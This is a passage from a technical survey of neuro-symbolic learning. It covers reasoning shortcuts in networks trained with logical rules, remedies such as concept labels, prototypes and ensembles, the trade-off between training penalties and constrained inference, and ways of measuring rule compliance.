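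Adding the equation "image of 5 + image of 5 = 10" rules out swapping 4 and 5, because a network that reads 5 as 4 would get 8. This equation fixes the reading of 5, and the first equation then fixes 4. Six readings remain because 2 and 3 are not yet fixed. Adding "image of 5 + image of 3 = 8" fixes 3 and therefore 2, which leaves only the correct reading.

Without the extra equations, the swapped network scores 100% on both accuracy and rule satisfaction, even on new handwriting, as long as the test uses the same two sums. The error appears when someone uses the digits differently, for example in 4 + 2, where this network would answer 8.

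Such errors can be dangerous. Suppose a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian appears still makes the car stop exactly when it should. If engineers put the same network into an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with a pedestrian in the road. More data for the original task wouldn't help, because the network already gives the right answer for every combination of pedestrians and lights.

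Rules over sequences have the same weakness. In a game where an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door, the agent can confuse the two objects without losing any reward. The confusion matters only when a later task treats them differently.

Researchers can find a reasoning shortcut by comparing the predicted concepts with the correct ones on a small labelled test set. They also measure collapse, the share of possible concept values that the network never predicts. Collapse shows when a network merges several digits into one, but not when it swaps them. A swap is easier to repair because people can rename the concepts after training, whereas renaming can't separate 6s from 8s if the network reads both as 6.

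### When the correct reading is the only one

Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out when shortcuts are possible. Let g be the true concepts in an input, β(g) the label that the rule derives from them, and α(g) the concepts that the network predicts when the truth is g. The number of shortcuts is

(number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

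The formula subtracts 1 for the correct mapping. In the car example, with pedestrians and red lights as the only concepts, three of the four combinations mean "stop". The network can map each of these three to any of the three and still predict the right label, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, 26 of them shortcuts. In general, a group of M combinations with the same label multiplies the number of mappings by M to the power of M.

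The number of shortcuts also depends on the network. When the label records whether exactly one of two yes/no images is "yes", a network that processes both images together has 15 shortcuts. A network that applies the same reader to each image separately has only one, which swaps "yes" and "no" on both images.

The formula assumes that each input determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the network fits the labels perfectly. It shows which wrong solutions fit as well as the right one, but not how often training reaches them. Switching between semantic loss, fuzzy logic and the other common ways of using a rule leaves these shortcuts unchanged, because these methods all agree with ordinary logic when the predicted concepts are certain.

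Conversely, if the count is zero, any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts, provided that spreading probability over concepts with different labels always leaves the label less certain than committing to one of them. Semantic loss meets this condition, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains, but some fuzzy losses don't.

Those results assume unlimited data. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) proved a result for finite training sets that applies when one reader processes each of k inputs separately. It requires that k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another. Digit sums meet this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. "Exactly one is yes" does not, because two yeses and two noes give the same label. If the condition holds, the error on concepts shrinks at least as fast as the k-th root of the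 error on labels. With two digits, a reader that gets 1% of sums wrong could still misread about 10% of digits.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the question as a puzzle in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (April 2026). Each kind of image is an unknown, each digit is a possible value, and the training equations are the clues. They assume that the rules are correct and, for most of their results, that different kinds of image have different values.

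Many shortcuts are symmetries of this puzzle, meaning exchanges of values that turn every solution into another. Suppose four images stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the clues are that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. The pair 0 and 3 can trade places with the pair 1 and 2, and each pair can be reversed, so there are eight solutions.

Takemura and colleagues prove that if a puzzle has only one solution, swapping two values in that solution always breaks a clue. But a puzzle can pass this test and still have several solutions. Suppose three images stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each value must be one more than the value before it, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two values never turns one solution into another, but shifting all three does. Even a puzzle with no symmetries can have several solutions, so symmetry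 doesn't explain every shortcut.

Labels for a few concepts can rule out the shortcuts that the rules allow. With r possible values per concept and k shortcuts, one needs at least log(k + 1) ÷ log r labels, rounded up. For the four images, this minimum is two, and two labels are enough. Labelling the first image as 0 leaves two solutions, and also labelling the second as 1 leaves one.

Checking whether shortcuts exist is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. On eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 outputs, however, a solver that stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts finished in about half a second or less. The digit-sum task MNIST-EvenOdd had 35 shortcuts, or one if different digits had to have different values. A driving task with 21 concepts, based on dashcam images, had at least 10,000 with or without that requirement. The researchers' repair algorithm had to fix the values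 of all 21 concepts to remove them. For the tasks other than digit sums, the researchers used two to eight made-up examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

This analysis involves no training, and a network may fail to find a solution even when only one exists. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue trained networks with the equations 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the digits being added can only be 0 to 4, a network could misread 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still satisfy every equation. Adding the equation 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading.

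| Method (digits read correctly, in %) | Four equations | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 too |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Zeros and ones make up 41% of the test images, so either wrong reading would produce a score of 41.1%. The extra equations then helped NeurASP and the matrix method, as the theory predicts.

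The networks in the other three rows failed to fit their training labels, which ordinary label accuracy would have revealed. Their results therefore don't show reasoning shortcuts, although Takemura and Inoue present them that way. A network that reads every image as 0 scores 19.1%, because that is the share of zeros among the images, but it gets three of the four training sums wrong. DeepProbLog's 0.2% means that it misread even the zeros. Since 0 + 0 = 0 can only be satisfied by reading both images as 0, a fault in the set-up seems likely.

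### Remedies and their costs

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training data contain only some combinations of digits. The table shows F1 scores for reading the digits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
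| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data achieved little by itself, but it worked well for two of the three systems when combined with an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

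**Reconstruction** adds a second network that has to rebuild the image from the predicted concepts. If the first network labels both 2s and 5s as 4, the label doesn't determine which digit to draw, so the reconstruction loss discourages merging. It doesn't discourage swapping, since an image of a 4 can be rebuilt from the label "5" as long as that label always stands for the same digit. Used alone, reconstruction had almost no effect on this task. It also makes training require more computation, and rebuilding a whole street scene from a few concepts is hardly feasible.

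Prototypes gave the best results for the fewest labels. The network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer an image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept is. For example, squared distances of 1 and 3 to two prototypes give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The rule can still change where images lie in the space, but the labelled examples remain as anchors throughout training.

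With semantic loss and one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised the share of digits read correctly from 8% to 98%. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached only 52%. On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised accuracy from 35% to 92%, but pretraining reached 91%.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that labelling one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image. The proof assumes that all images of a concept end up closest to the same prototype, which is plausible for digits but less so for street scenes. They labelled all 21 concepts in 126 dashcam images and used DeepProbLog. F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, though collapse fell from 82% to 35%. On the coloured shapes, leaving one concept without a labelled example reduced F1 with semantic loss from 0.92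 to 0.73, and leaving out two reduced it to 0.55.

Training on several tasks at once adds rules instead of concept labels, but the tasks have to complement each other. For the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, also asking whether the first digit is larger reduces the 60 possible readings to 15. Asking for the product instead leaves four, because 5 × 4 is also 20 and 2 × 3 is also 6. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* recommends adding the product and mistakenly states that only the correct reading then fits. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the correct reading. The overview lists this remedy as successful on digit sums and untested on visual logic puzzles and driving. Each additional task needs its own set of labels.

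Ensembles can show where shortcuts are, though they don't remove them. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task, with an extra loss that encourages them to find different solutions, and averages their predictions. If half of them read an image as 4 and half as 5, the average is split between the two. Where the rules allow only one reading, the networks have to agree. A single network with independent outputs usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty.

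According to the overview, bears identified unreliable concepts better than other ways of estimating uncertainty. It needed only five to ten networks, but training them still takes several times as much computation as training one. A newer method, NeSyDM, matched or improved on bears with a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step. People can also use the uncertainty estimates to decide which concepts to label, starting with those on which the bears networks disagree most. In tests, this took fewer labels than choosing concepts by the uncertainty of a single network.

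## When a training penalty helps, and when to enforce the rule at prediction

A penalty changes what the network learns, while constrained inference leaves the network alone and corrects its answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, worked out how each affects the error of a classifier that gives every input one label. They describe a model by two numbers. Its risk is the average probability that it gives to wrong labels, and its violation is the average probability that it gives to forbidden ones. With a penalty of weight w, training minimises

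risk + w × violation.

### What a penalty can cost

A penalty can increase the risk even if the rule is always correct. Suppose that all inputs look alike and that the network can represent only two predictions:

| | Correct label | Allowed but wrong | Forbidden | Risk | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

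Without a penalty, training selects model A. With a penalty of weight 1, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.42, so training selects B and the risk rises by 0.10. Model B breaks the rule less because it favours a label that is allowed but wrong. Similarly, semantic loss made many paths valid without making them correct.

Wang and colleagues prove that the extra risk is at most the weight times the avoidable violation. The avoidable violation is the most accurate model's violation minus the lowest violation any available model can reach. In the example, the limit on extra risk is 1 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.18. With a weight of 2 and violations of 0.05 and 0.01, it is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The bound holds because training minimises the sum of risk and penalty, so a lower penalty must offset any extra risk relative to the most accurate model. The penalty can fall by at most the weight times the avoidable violation.

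The penalty does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate model also breaks the rule as little as possible. A large network comes close to this when the true labels obey the rule, because a perfect classifier would minimise both the prediction error and the penalty.

### What a penalty can gain

A training penalty narrows the set of models that training can produce. Risk can't exceed 1, so if the penalty has weight w, the trained model's violation is at most 1/w above the lowest reachable violation. The smaller set makes training less likely to pick a model that fits the labelled examples by luck and fails on new ones. Narrowing the set requires no labels, because violation can be measured on unlabelled inputs.

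Wang and colleagues calculate the gain for a simple linear classifier and a rule that excludes one class. With c classes and m labelled examples, their bound on the error due to limited data falls from √(c/m) to, at best, halfway between √(c/m) and √((c − 1)/m). With 10 classes and 100 labels, the bound falls from 0.316 to 0.308 at best. With 10,000 labels, it falls from 0.0316 to 0.0308, which hardly matters.

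The calculation assumes a violation below 1/12, which the penalty guarantees only when its weight is above 12. At a weight of 12, an avoidable violation of 0.001 can raise the risk by as much as 0.012, more than the 0.008 saved with 100 labels. Both figures are worst-case limits, so the penalty could still help in practice. A more informative rule would also exclude more models.

When the penalty weight w is 1 or less, the limit of 1/w on violations has no effect, because no violation exceeds 1. The theory therefore probably doesn't explain why semantic loss helped Xu and colleagues so much with few labels, since they used a weight of 0.005. Their loss uses logarithms, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but most of that gain came from rewarding confident predictions.

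### When constrained inference lowers the risk

Constrained inference can make forbidden labels less likely without excluding them, by subtracting a strength s from each one's raw score before the softmax. This multiplies the label's probability by e^(−s), after which all probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The factor is 0.37 for a strength of 1, 0.018 for a strength of 4, and 0 for an infinite strength, which is equivalent to strict enforcement.

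Wang and colleagues measure risk by cross-entropy in this part of the theory. If the rule allows the true label, the rescaling raises that label's probability. If the rule wrongly forbids the true label, the loss rises by s, less a small gain from the rescaling. The rule's noise is the share of true labels it forbids.

They prove that some strength lowers the cross-entropy if, and only if, the model's violation is greater than the rule's noise. In other words, the model must break the rule more often than the true data do. The first small increase in strength lowers the cross-entropy at a rate equal to the violation minus the noise, and each further increase helps less. They also give a lower bound on the improvement:

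improvement ≥ violation × (1 − e^(−s)) − s × noise.

For a violation of 0.10 and a noise of 0.03, this gives:

| Strength | Gain from allowed labels | Cost of wrongly forbidden labels | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.030 | +0.033 |
| 1.2 | 0.070 | 0.036 | +0.034 |
| 3.2 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.120 | −0.022 |

The gain in the second column can never exceed the violation of 0.10, while the cost keeps growing with the strength.

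If the bound is negative, enforcement can still improve the cross-entropy, but it isn't guaranteed to. The exact gain on an input with forbidden probability v is −ln(1 − v(1 − e^(−s))), which can be far larger than the gain used in the bound when v is high. If the model gives forbidden labels a probability of 0.10 on every input, enforcing the rule at strength 4 worsens the cross-entropy by 0.017. If it instead gives them 0.90 on one input in nine and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.10, but the same enforcement improves the cross-entropy by 0.12.

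Strictly enforcing a noisy rule makes the cross-entropy infinite, because some true labels get a probability of zero. Accuracy suffers much less, because enforcement can make a correct answer wrong only if the rule forbids that answer. If the rule forbids the true label in 3% of examples (a noise of 0.03), accuracy can fall by at most 3 percentage points, and it may well rise.

If the rule has no noise, strict enforcement lowers the cross-entropy by exactly the semantic loss. Training with enforcement, as in a semantic probabilistic layer, therefore subtracts the semantic loss from the cross-entropy, whereas a penalty adds it. The penalty discourages violations, but when a model is trained with enforcement, its raw predictions can still violate the rule because enforcement removes the violations anyway. Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement during training gives a risk at least as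 low as enforcement added afterwards. Papay and colleagues proved a similar result for sequences.

### Combining the two

A strong penalty can leave constrained inference with nothing to improve. Suppose the noise is 0.03 and the lowest reachable violation is 0.01. With a penalty weight of 50, the trained model's violation is at most 1/50 + 0.01 = 0.03, which is no higher than the noise. The network then already follows the rule at least as closely as the true labels do, so no strength of constrained inference can lower the cross-entropy, and a high strength will usually raise it. The theorem guarantees this for weights of 50 or more, but a smaller weight may have the same effect.

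A weak penalty can work well with enforcement during training. For the model that gives forbidden labels a probability of 0.10 on every input, with a noise of 0.03 and a strength of 1, any penalty weight below about 0.88 guarantees a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training. If the rule has no noise and enforcement is strict, any weight is safe, but only because the corrected predictions never break the rule, so the penalty is always zero.

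The theory covers only classifiers that choose one label with a softmax. Wang and colleagues leave outputs with many parts, such as routes, to future work. The results on penalties and on inference use different measures of risk, so one can't subtract the improvement of 0.033 from the added risk of 0.08. The basic comparisons average over all possible inputs and assume that training finds the best available model. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the violation, but estimating the noise requires correct labels.

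### Rules help more when labels are scarce

*Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* tests how the benefit of a rule changes with the amount of training data. In it, Li and Srikumar build rules into the network instead of adding a penalty. For a rule "if Z then Y", they add a multiple of Z's fuzzy truth value to the raw score of Y, both in training and at prediction. The network can still predict against the rule if its own score for Y is low enough.

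They tried this on three language tasks:

- In reading comprehension, the network matches words in a question with words in a paragraph. The rule favours matching words that a public database lists as related.
- In textual inference, a similar rule matches words between the two sentences.
- In chunking, the network divides a sentence into phrases. Four rules exclude certain pairs of neighbouring tags, and a fifth prevents nouns from being tagged as part of a verb phrase or prepositional phrase.

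The table shows averages of three runs, as F1 for reading comprehension and accuracy for the other two.

| Task | Share of training data | Without rules | With rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10% | 57.5 | 61.5 | 4.0 |
| | 20% | 65.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| | 100% | 75.7 | 77.4 | 1.7 |
| Textual inference | 1% | 61.2 | 64.9 | 3.7 |
| | 10% | 78.9 | 80.1 | 1.2 |
| | 100% | 87.1 | 86.9 | −0.2 |
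| Chunking | 5% | 87.2 | 88.9 | 1.7 |
| | 20% | 90.9 | 92.1 | 1.2 |
| | 100% | 94.1 | 94.8 | 0.7 |

The gains mostly shrink as the data grow, as the theory would predict. On the full textual inference set of over half a million examples, the rule no longer helps. Xu and colleagues likewise found almost no change in accuracy when they trained with all the labels.

A rule with many exceptions can help too if labels are scarce enough. Li and Srikumar added the rule that one sentence doesn't entail another if some of their important words have no match, even though they had found many counterexamples to it. The rule raised accuracy by 1.3 points with 1% of the data and by 0.4 with 10%, but lowered accuracy by 0.1 with all the data.

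These results don't isolate the benefit of narrowing the set of models, because the word database and the list of nouns also give the network new information. ELMo's better word representations helped far more than the rule did. With 10% of the reading comprehension data, ELMo raised F1 from 57.5 to 71.8, and adding the rule raised it to 73.0. With all the data, the rule added only 0.2 points to ELMo's 83.9.

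### A penalty and a layer on 18 tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested semantic probabilistic layers on the 18 tasks they used for semantic loss, which had a weight of 1. With correct formulas written by language models, it changed F1 by an average of 0.00 to +0.02, depending on which model wrote them. With the researchers' own formulas, the average gain over all 18 tasks was about 0.01 for semantic loss and 0.02 for the layer.

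These averages are small, but the individual results vary widely. The table gives the results obtained using the researchers' own formulas, for tasks where at least one method made a difference. The layer's predictions always obey the rule.

| Task | F1: no rule | F1: semantic loss | F1: layer | Valid: no rule | Valid: semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11% | 23% |
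| Sushi rankings | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 6% | 88% |
| Warcraft routes | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 86% | 91% |
| Driving scenes | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 65% | 81% |
| Products of digits, in binary | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 94% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 63% | 70% |

Semantic loss helps mainly on heavily constrained tasks, and Sudoku accounts for most of the average gain. Even on Sudoku, F1 varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10 without the loss and 0.05 with it.

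The layer did better than semantic loss on rankings, routes and driving scenes, where the hard part is choosing among the valid outputs. Its largest gain was on products of digits. That gain probably concerns outputs that rarely occur, because all three methods got 98% to 99% of the individual outputs right. On CIFAR-100, the layer did much worse than a network with no rule.

However, the layer also changes the last part of the network, so these differences don't come only from enforcing the rule. The layer's results also varied between logically equivalent formulas. On CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.87 with the researchers' formula but only 0.80 or 0.81 with equivalent ones from three language models. On Sudoku, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 across equivalent formulas. Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain this variation. It may arise because equivalent formulas compile into circuits of different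 shapes, and the network has to learn to predict the circuit's parameters. Given how much the scores vary, the gap of 0.06 between semantic loss and the layer on Sudoku is too small to favour either method.

Wrong formulas did more damage in the layer than with semantic loss. The overly strict formula that lowered F1 by 0.05 with semantic loss lowered it by 0.11 in the layer, compared with the correct formula. Two other formulas that were just as strict lowered the layer's F1 by 0.26 and 0.36. Lenient formulas did little harm. Two that allowed 19 times as many outputs as they should have on CIFAR-10 scored about the same as correct formulas from the same language models.

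The layer also guarantees only that predictions satisfy the formula it contains. With one wrong formula for the driving scenes, none of its predictions obeyed the true rules.

### Requirements for driving scenes

The driving task comes from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which sets 243 requirements for labeling 22 videos filmed from a car. Boxes in the videos mark road users and traffic lights. Each box can have several of 41 labels, which describe what it contains, what that is doing and where it is. Most requirements forbid two labels on the same box, such as "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". Others state, for instance, that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the requirements allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion combinations of labels, or one in 440,000.

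The researchers trained six video detectors without these rules. Whatever the threshold for accepting a label, more than 90% of each detector's predictions broke at least one requirement, and at a threshold of 0.9 the figure reached 99%. The threshold itself causes some of these violations, because every box must have at least one label for what it contains, and a prediction breaks this rule if no such label scores above the threshold. In the simpler version of the task that Bortolotti and colleagues used in 2026, a network trained without the rules broke them in only 35% of its predictions.

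A more accurate detector wasn't necessarily more compliant. One called RCGRU was more accurate than another called C2D but broke the requirements more often.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a rule penalty, a correction of the output, or both. RCGRU with both gave the best result. Its score for finding and labelling objects rose from 30.78 to 31.81 when a box had to overlap the true box by at least 50%, and from 15.98 to 17.27 when the required overlap was 75%. All its predictions obeyed the rules. The gain is modest, and chance may have contributed, since this was the best result from nine ways of adding the rules to that detector.

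These conditions suit enforcement because the researchers kept only requirements that every label in the dataset satisfied. They dropped "nothing can move both towards and away from the car" because some labels mistakenly contradicted it. If they had kept it, correct predictions would have counted as errors wherever those labels were wrong.

### Penalties and hard enforcement for numerical rules

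Much of the recent work on this choice concerns rules about numbers, such as physical laws. *DiffSlack*, one of several such methods from 2026, is typical in its criticism of penalties.

According to *DiffSlack* (2026), the success of a training penalty depends on its weight, the quality of the optimisation and how well the training data cover the possible inputs.

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) shows how hard it can be to choose a penalty weight. In a model of a distillation process, a network without a penalty had a mean squared error of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ and an average violation of 0.239. Among penalty weights from 0.1 to 100, the smallest gave the best fit, but the error was 2.4 × 10⁻³ and the violation was still 0.205. The error grew more than 50,000-fold for a 14% reduction in violation. Such a large jump may mean that the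 two errors aren't on the same scale, but the paper also found no single weight that gave both a good fit and a low violation.

Several methods from 2026 instead add a layer that enforces the rules and train the network with that layer in place. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear rules and argues that adding a correction only after training may give worse results, in line with the theory. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) moves each output to the nearest point that satisfies a combination of logical and linear rules, and these rules can differ from input to input. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear rules by adjusting the output in repeated small steps. It reports that in a control problem this satisfied the rules closely without making the solutions worse.

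An enforced rule can still distort the output. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, study networks that generate artificial data, such as records of taxi trips, in which the drop-off must come after the pick-up. They compare three methods:

- A penalty lowers the generator's score when a record breaks the rule.
- A clamping layer moves each invalid value to the nearest allowed one. If the generator puts the drop-off three minutes before the pick-up, the layer moves it to the moment of the pick-up, and the trip takes no time.
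- In the third method, the network generates the pick-up time and a positive duration, and the system adds them to get the drop-off time. Every record is then valid, and the network can learn realistic durations.

In a dataset of molecules, certain energies must come in a fixed order. The penalty raised the average rate at which generated molecules satisfied each ordering from 49% without any rule to 58%. The difference between two energies can be 100,000 times smaller than the energies themselves, so the penalty gives a useful gradient for very few samples.

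The other two methods always produced valid molecules. To check whether the energy differences in those molecules were realistic, Upreti and Belle measured how far the distribution of these differences was from the real one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 1.00 with clamping and 0.04 with the third method. For taxi trips, it was 0.57 and 0.10. Checking each column separately did not reveal the problem.

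Clamping works well when the differences are about as large as the values themselves. It gave more realistic differences than the third method on five of six ordinary datasets. Upreti and Belle therefore recommend choosing the method separately for each constrained value.

### Measuring compliance

Benchmarks usually report only accuracy, which treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose a system has to name Alice's spouse, and the database lists Alice as Daniel's sister. "Daniel" and "Christopher" may both be wrong, but only "Daniel" breaks the rule that siblings cannot marry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026) propose a Rule Violation Score that captures this difference. It can be computed from the known facts, the predictions and the rules, without knowing the correct answers.

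The score treats two kinds of rule differently. For a hard rule, which allows no exceptions, it counts the contradictions that the predictions cause. For a soft rule, it compares the predictions with the data:

score = share of cases where the predictions contradict the rule ÷ share where the known facts do.

If the known facts break a rule in 1% of cases and the model's predictions break it in 3%, the score is 3. A score above 1 means the model breaks the rule more often than the data do, which is close to the condition under which constrained inference can help. However, the theory uses probabilities, and this score uses definite predictions.

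Checking how often the known facts contradict a rule can also expose a bad rule before training. In a dataset of family relations, the facts contradicted "if Y is X's son, X is Y's father" in 46.7% of cases, because X may be the mother.

Delplanque and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well they obeyed the rules. On FB15k-237, a large collection of general facts, a neural network called CompGCN and a rule-based system called AnyBURL ranked the correct answers almost equally well, but CompGCN caused 47.7 contradictions per hard rule and AnyBURL caused 1.1. On the family relations, CompGCN ranked answers better than UniKER, which combines a neural method with rules, but caused 426 contradictions per hard rule, compared with 62.5 for UniKER.

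Counting violations of hard rules doesn't detect vacuous satisfaction. The count also depends on how many predictions a model makes, so shares are easier to compare. For one rule about brothers and sisters, CompGCN's predictions contradicted the rule in 1,160 of 4,626 cases (25%), and UniKER's in 35 of 3,158 (1%).

The score also checks each prediction separately against the known facts, so it can miss contradictions between predictions. For example, a model might predict in one answer that Bob is Alice's husband and in another that he is her brother, and each answer may fit the known facts. Delplanque and colleagues leave evaluating several predictions together to future work.
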